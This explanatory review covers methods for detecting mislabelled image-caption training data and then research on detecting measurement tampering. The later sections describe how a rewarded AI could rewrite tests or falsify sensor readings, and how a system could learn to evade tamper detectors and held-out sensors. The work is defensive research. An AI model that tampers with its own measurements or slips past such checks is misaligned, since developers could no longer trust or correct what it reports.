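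Datasets for training vision-language models mostly pair pictures with captions from the web. These captions are free text with no fixed list of classes to count, so developers often use CLIP to measure how well each picture matches its caption and discard the pairs with the lowest similarity.

In *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe a program that pastes an extra object into a picture and checks whether the caption changes as it should. If it adds a cow to a picture of two dogs, for example, the new caption should mention one cow and still mention the dogs. They designed the test for captioning software, but an adapted version also found 151 wrong labels in the training captions of MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

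Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, kept the CLIP comparison and added evidence from similar examples in the same dataset. Their method, LEMoN, works in three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the picture and its caption, using CLIP.
2. Find the pictures most similar to this one, and measure how far their captions are from this caption.
3. Find the captions most similar to this one, and measure how far their pictures are from this picture.

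The method then calculates

score = direct distance + β × average caption distance + γ × average picture distance

where β and γ set the weight of the two neighbour comparisons. A high score suggests a wrong caption. Within each average, a neighbour counts for less if it is not very similar or if its own picture and caption match badly, since its caption may be wrong too.

In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a train has a caption that describes a plane seen from the front. Similar photographs have captions about trains, and similar captions accompany photographs of planes, so both neighbour comparisons are evidence that the caption is wrong.

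The neighbours help when the direct comparison is inconclusive. Suppose CLIP gives the same distance to an unusual but correct caption and to a wrong one. With β and γ both set to 1, the scores might be:

| | Direct distance | Captions of similar pictures | Pictures with similar captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but correct caption | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Wrong caption | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.85 |

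CLIP may misjudge how well a particular phrase describes a particular picture. The neighbour steps compare text with text and pictures with pictures, and average the results over many examples. But the same CLIP model produces all the distances, so the three comparisons are not independent.

Zhang and colleagues also derived how much information the neighbours provide. On average, a wrong caption's neighbour score exceeds a correct one's by

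share of neighbours with the same meaning × share of neighbours with correct labels × difference in distance

where the last term is how much farther apart unrelated examples are than examples with the same meaning. If 80% of the neighbours have the same meaning and 60% have correct labels, the gap in scores is 48% of that difference. If none of the neighbours has a correct label, the gap is zero. The derivation assumes that wrong labels are equally common around every example, as they would be if people made mistakes at random.

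### Results on eight datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared LEMoN with 12 other methods on eight datasets. Four have class labels with errors that were made by people or came from the web. The other four have captions or longer texts, and they replaced about 40% of those captions and texts with text from other examples. The table gives each method's AUC for telling wrong labels from correct ones.

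| Dataset | CLIP similarity alone | Best other method | LEMoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 92.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 80.8% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| miniImageNet (photographs) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 69.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 94.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| MS COCO (captions) | 93.8% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
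| Film posters and plot summaries | 85.1% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 64.1% | 62.9% | 70.4% |

Some of the rival methods had an advantage over LEMoN. The best rival on both CIFAR datasets trains a new classifier on each dataset, which LEMoN doesn't need to do. The best rival on the two caption datasets had already been trained on correct MS COCO captions, and it did no better than guessing on X-rays.

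Confident learning had an AUC of only 59.5% on miniImageNet, but AUC understates its performance because the method produces a list of suspect labels instead of a graded score. F1 is a fairer comparison, and on that measure confident learning reached 37.7% against 76.9% for LEMoN. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer, at 88.2% and 92.0%.

LEMoN's scores in the table depend on settings that the researchers tuned with examples already known to be right or wrong. A few hundred such examples are enough. With fixed settings instead, AUC fell by 1.6 points on average, and LEMoN did worse than CLIP similarity did on Flickr30k, MS COCO and the film posters. A developer with no checked examples might therefore do as well with CLIP similarity alone.

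Better detection also made little difference to the models trained afterwards. On MS COCO, a captioning model trained on the corrupted data scored 35.0 on BLEU-4, which measures how closely captions match the wording of human-written ones. Removing the most suspicious 40% of examples raised the score to 38.0 with LEMoN and 37.8 with CLIP similarity. A model trained on entirely correct captions scored 37.9, so either filter recovered nearly all the loss.

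Filtering can also make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues took 2.9 million picture-caption pairs from the web, kept the million with the least suspicious scores, and trained a new CLIP model on them. With either scoring method, the new model classified pictures less accurately than one trained on the full set. Filtering had removed nearly two-thirds of the data, including many useful examples.

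### Errors that the checker shares

The artificial errors in these tests were mostly random swaps, which are easier to detect than consistent mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch on the X-rays, 40% of which had the wrong report, then used it to look for those same errors. LEMoN's AUC was 77.2% with this model, compared with 70.4% with a general biomedical model. Because the wrong reports did not form a consistent pattern, the model could still learn how a typical X-ray and its report fit together.

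The AUC was 88.5% with a model trained on correct X-ray reports. A checker trained on doubtful data can therefore be useful, but one trained on reliable data from the same field is considerably better. If radiologists had consistently mistaken one disease for another, the checker would have learned the mistake, and the wrong reports would have matched their neighbours' reports, which would have contained the same mistake.

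The opposite mistake is to flag a correct label because the example is rare. A photograph of an unusual animal may have no similar pictures in the dataset, so its nearest neighbours are captioned pictures of other animals. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may flag rare concepts, dialect phrases and pictures of minority groups. A model trained on the filtered data would then do worse on those cases.

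Zhang and colleagues also ran LEMoN on four datasets without adding errors, and examined the 200 most suspicious examples in each without knowing which method had chosen them. Of the examples LEMoN chose, 10% were mislabelled in CIFAR-10, 20.5% in CIFAR-100, 25.5% in MS COCO and 41% in Flickr30k. CLIP similarity alone found fewer errors in every dataset, with the mislabelled share ranging from 5.5% in CIFAR-10 to 32.5% in Flickr30k. If CIFAR-10's overall error rate is about 0.5%, as in its test set, 200 random pictures would contain about one error, compared with 20 among LEMoN's 200. But deleting all 200 would also remove 180 correctly labelled pictures, so Zhang and colleagues recommend passing flagged examples to an expert instead of deleting them automatically.

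### When the system can alter its own measurements

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding it for good results, and the measurement of each result acts as the label. For example, they might reward a programming model when its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing correct code or by altering the tests so that they always pass. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied how to tell these cases apart when the system has falsified every measurement, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*.

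If the system in training tampers with all the measurements so that they agree, a consistency check between them can't detect it. When every measurement indicates success, Roger and colleagues call the case a real positive if the result was achieved and a fake positive if it was not.

They assume the developer has two sets of cases. In the trusted set, people understand what the system did well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements are correct. This might be data from early training, when the system was still imitating human demonstrations. The untrusted set is larger and contains behaviour that people don't fully understand. Some of its successes are fake, but the developer doesn't know which.

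The researchers built four datasets with this structure.

| Dataset | Question to answer | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a "diamond" still in a list after a short program has run? | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the list | Programs made only of simple actions that can't falsify the readings |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in a story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transaction records | Stories in simple language, from a narrower set of prompts |
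| Text properties | Did a text meet a condition that triggers three changes? | Happy emotions, predictions and film references in the changed text | Texts without other instructions that produce similar changes |
| Function correctness | Does a piece of code solve the stated problem? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Code of four lines or fewer |

In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the diamond is gone but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the program has changed the other two readings. A fake positive in the last dataset can occur without deception. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

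### Looking inside the model for a second channel

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the program, story or text. To predict that a reading will be falsely positive, the model may have to work out that the diamond is gone and that the program has changed the reading. Its internal activity might then contain the true answer, and the researchers tried to extract it as a second channel. They compared four main methods, none of which uses the true answers for the untrusted set:

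- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a simple classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activity to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones where the measurements disagree. The idea is that disagreement often comes from a failed attempt at tampering, and that a successful attempt looks similar inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted set. Both real and fake positives may differ from the trusted cases, but the fake ones may differ more.
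- Probing after concept erasure removes the internal signal for "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted set. The probe has to find another signal, which might be the true result.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases where they were. This should discourage it from learning that tampering leads to success.

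On the vault dataset, all four methods beat a classifier trained on the trusted set alone. The AUC for telling real positives from fake ones was 93% for the evidence probe, 91% for dirtiness probing and 89% for exclusion fine-tuning. The paper compares these results with a probe trained on the true answers, but describes the gap as large in one place and small in another.

A detector with an AUC of 93% could remove most of the fake successes, but it would also reject many real ones. In one test, the researchers set a threshold meant to let through 5% of fake successes, and it let through 3.8%. If the scores of real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, this threshold would also reject about 38% of the real ones. In the untrusted training data, it would reduce the share of apparent successes that are fake from 20% to about 1.5%. The filter may be worthwhile, because rewarding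 a fake success teaches the system to tamper, while rejecting a real one mostly wastes an example.

The results were weaker on the other datasets. The evidence probe did best on the stories but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning failed there. Some simple methods scored well below 50%, so they tended to pick fake successes over real ones. On text properties, the evidence and dirtiness probes beat the simple methods but remained well below a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, none of the four methods beat the simple ones.

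Two differences between the datasets help explain this. The evidence probe depends on failed tampering leaving the measurements in disagreement. In the vault and story datasets, disagreement is strong evidence that something interfered with a measurement. But honest code often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests mostly indicates an ordinary bug. The model also predicted the test results poorly, with an AUC of about 77% for individual tests, so its internal activity may not have contained a clear answer to extract.

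The researchers wrote or generated the examples in these experiments in advance. No AI system did the tampering, and nothing in the data was designed to evade the detector. A system rewarded for passing the detector would be pushed towards tampering that the detector misses, much like an attacker who knows about a defence. Roger and colleagues recommend testing for this with systems trained to avoid detection.

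Someone other than the AI system may also interfere with the measurements. If an intruder tries to falsify a camera's footage and the AI system stops the attempt, the model may still contain signs of tampering, and the detector could penalise the system for protecting the camera.

The method also requires several measurements that would be reliable if nobody tampered with them. Roger and colleagues give the example of a power plant, where meters could show whether an AI system is generating electricity or just buying and reselling it. Research is harder to measure because people may be unable to judge an unfinished idea even when every record of it is genuine.

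### Later attempts

The vault dataset takes its scenario from earlier theoretical work. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the reason a set of observations looks right when nobody has tampered with the sensors. A program would then check whether that reason applies to each new case. For example, a camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If someone replaces the video feed, the image may look the same, but that reason no longer applies.

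Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors based on this idea. They used models trained to behave differently in certain contexts and looked for internal activity that differed from the norm in training. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones.

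*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity in the trusted set, where "the diamond is in the vault" and "the readings show a diamond" are always true or false together. A classifier can learn either rule and make no mistakes on this data. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the trusted data but disagree on some new cases. One might learn to detect the diamond and another to predict the readings. The method was competitive on the measurement tampering datasets without using any measurements from the untrusted set. The disagreement shows that the training data supports more than one rule, but the developer still needs other evidence to choose the right one.

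### Keeping some sensors out of training

A developer could also keep some sensors out of training. Suppose a vault has two cameras, and the system's reward depends only on the first. Training then doesn't encourage the system to falsify the second. If the system replaces the first camera's feed to hide that the vault is empty, the second still shows the empty vault, and the developer can see that the cameras disagree.

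The comparison requires knowing how the two sensors' readings should relate when nobody has tampered with them. This is simple for identical cameras side by side, because their pictures should match except for a small shift.

The main objection is that tampering with the training sensor may also falsify the held-out one. If the system puts a picture of a diamond in front of the first camera, the second may record the same picture, even if the system doesn't know the second camera exists. Adding more training cameras can make this worse. Replacing the feed may be the easiest way to falsify a single camera, but with 20 cameras it may be easier to make a convincing fake diamond, which would also falsify the images from any held-out camera.

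A sensor held out of training is more useful if it measures something that the training sensors don't. If the training sensors are cameras pointed at a diamond, for example, a picture or a false video feed wouldn't affect a scale under the diamond. A fake diamond would have to match the real one's weight as well as its appearance, and training on the cameras gives the system no reason to match the weight. The extra protection disappears if the easiest fake to make happens to weigh the same.

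The developer also has to decide what to do when the held-out sensor exposes tampering. If the developer retrains the system until it passes, the sensor becomes part of the training. Suppose each new version tampers in a different way, and the sensor detects 90% of those ways. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes while still tampering is about 65%, and the developer would keep that version because it passed.

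Roger and colleagues considered using held-out measurements, from human judgement or another sensor, to identify examples of tampering for the trusted set. They left such examples out of their datasets because they wanted methods that would still work if the system could also deceive the additional measurement.
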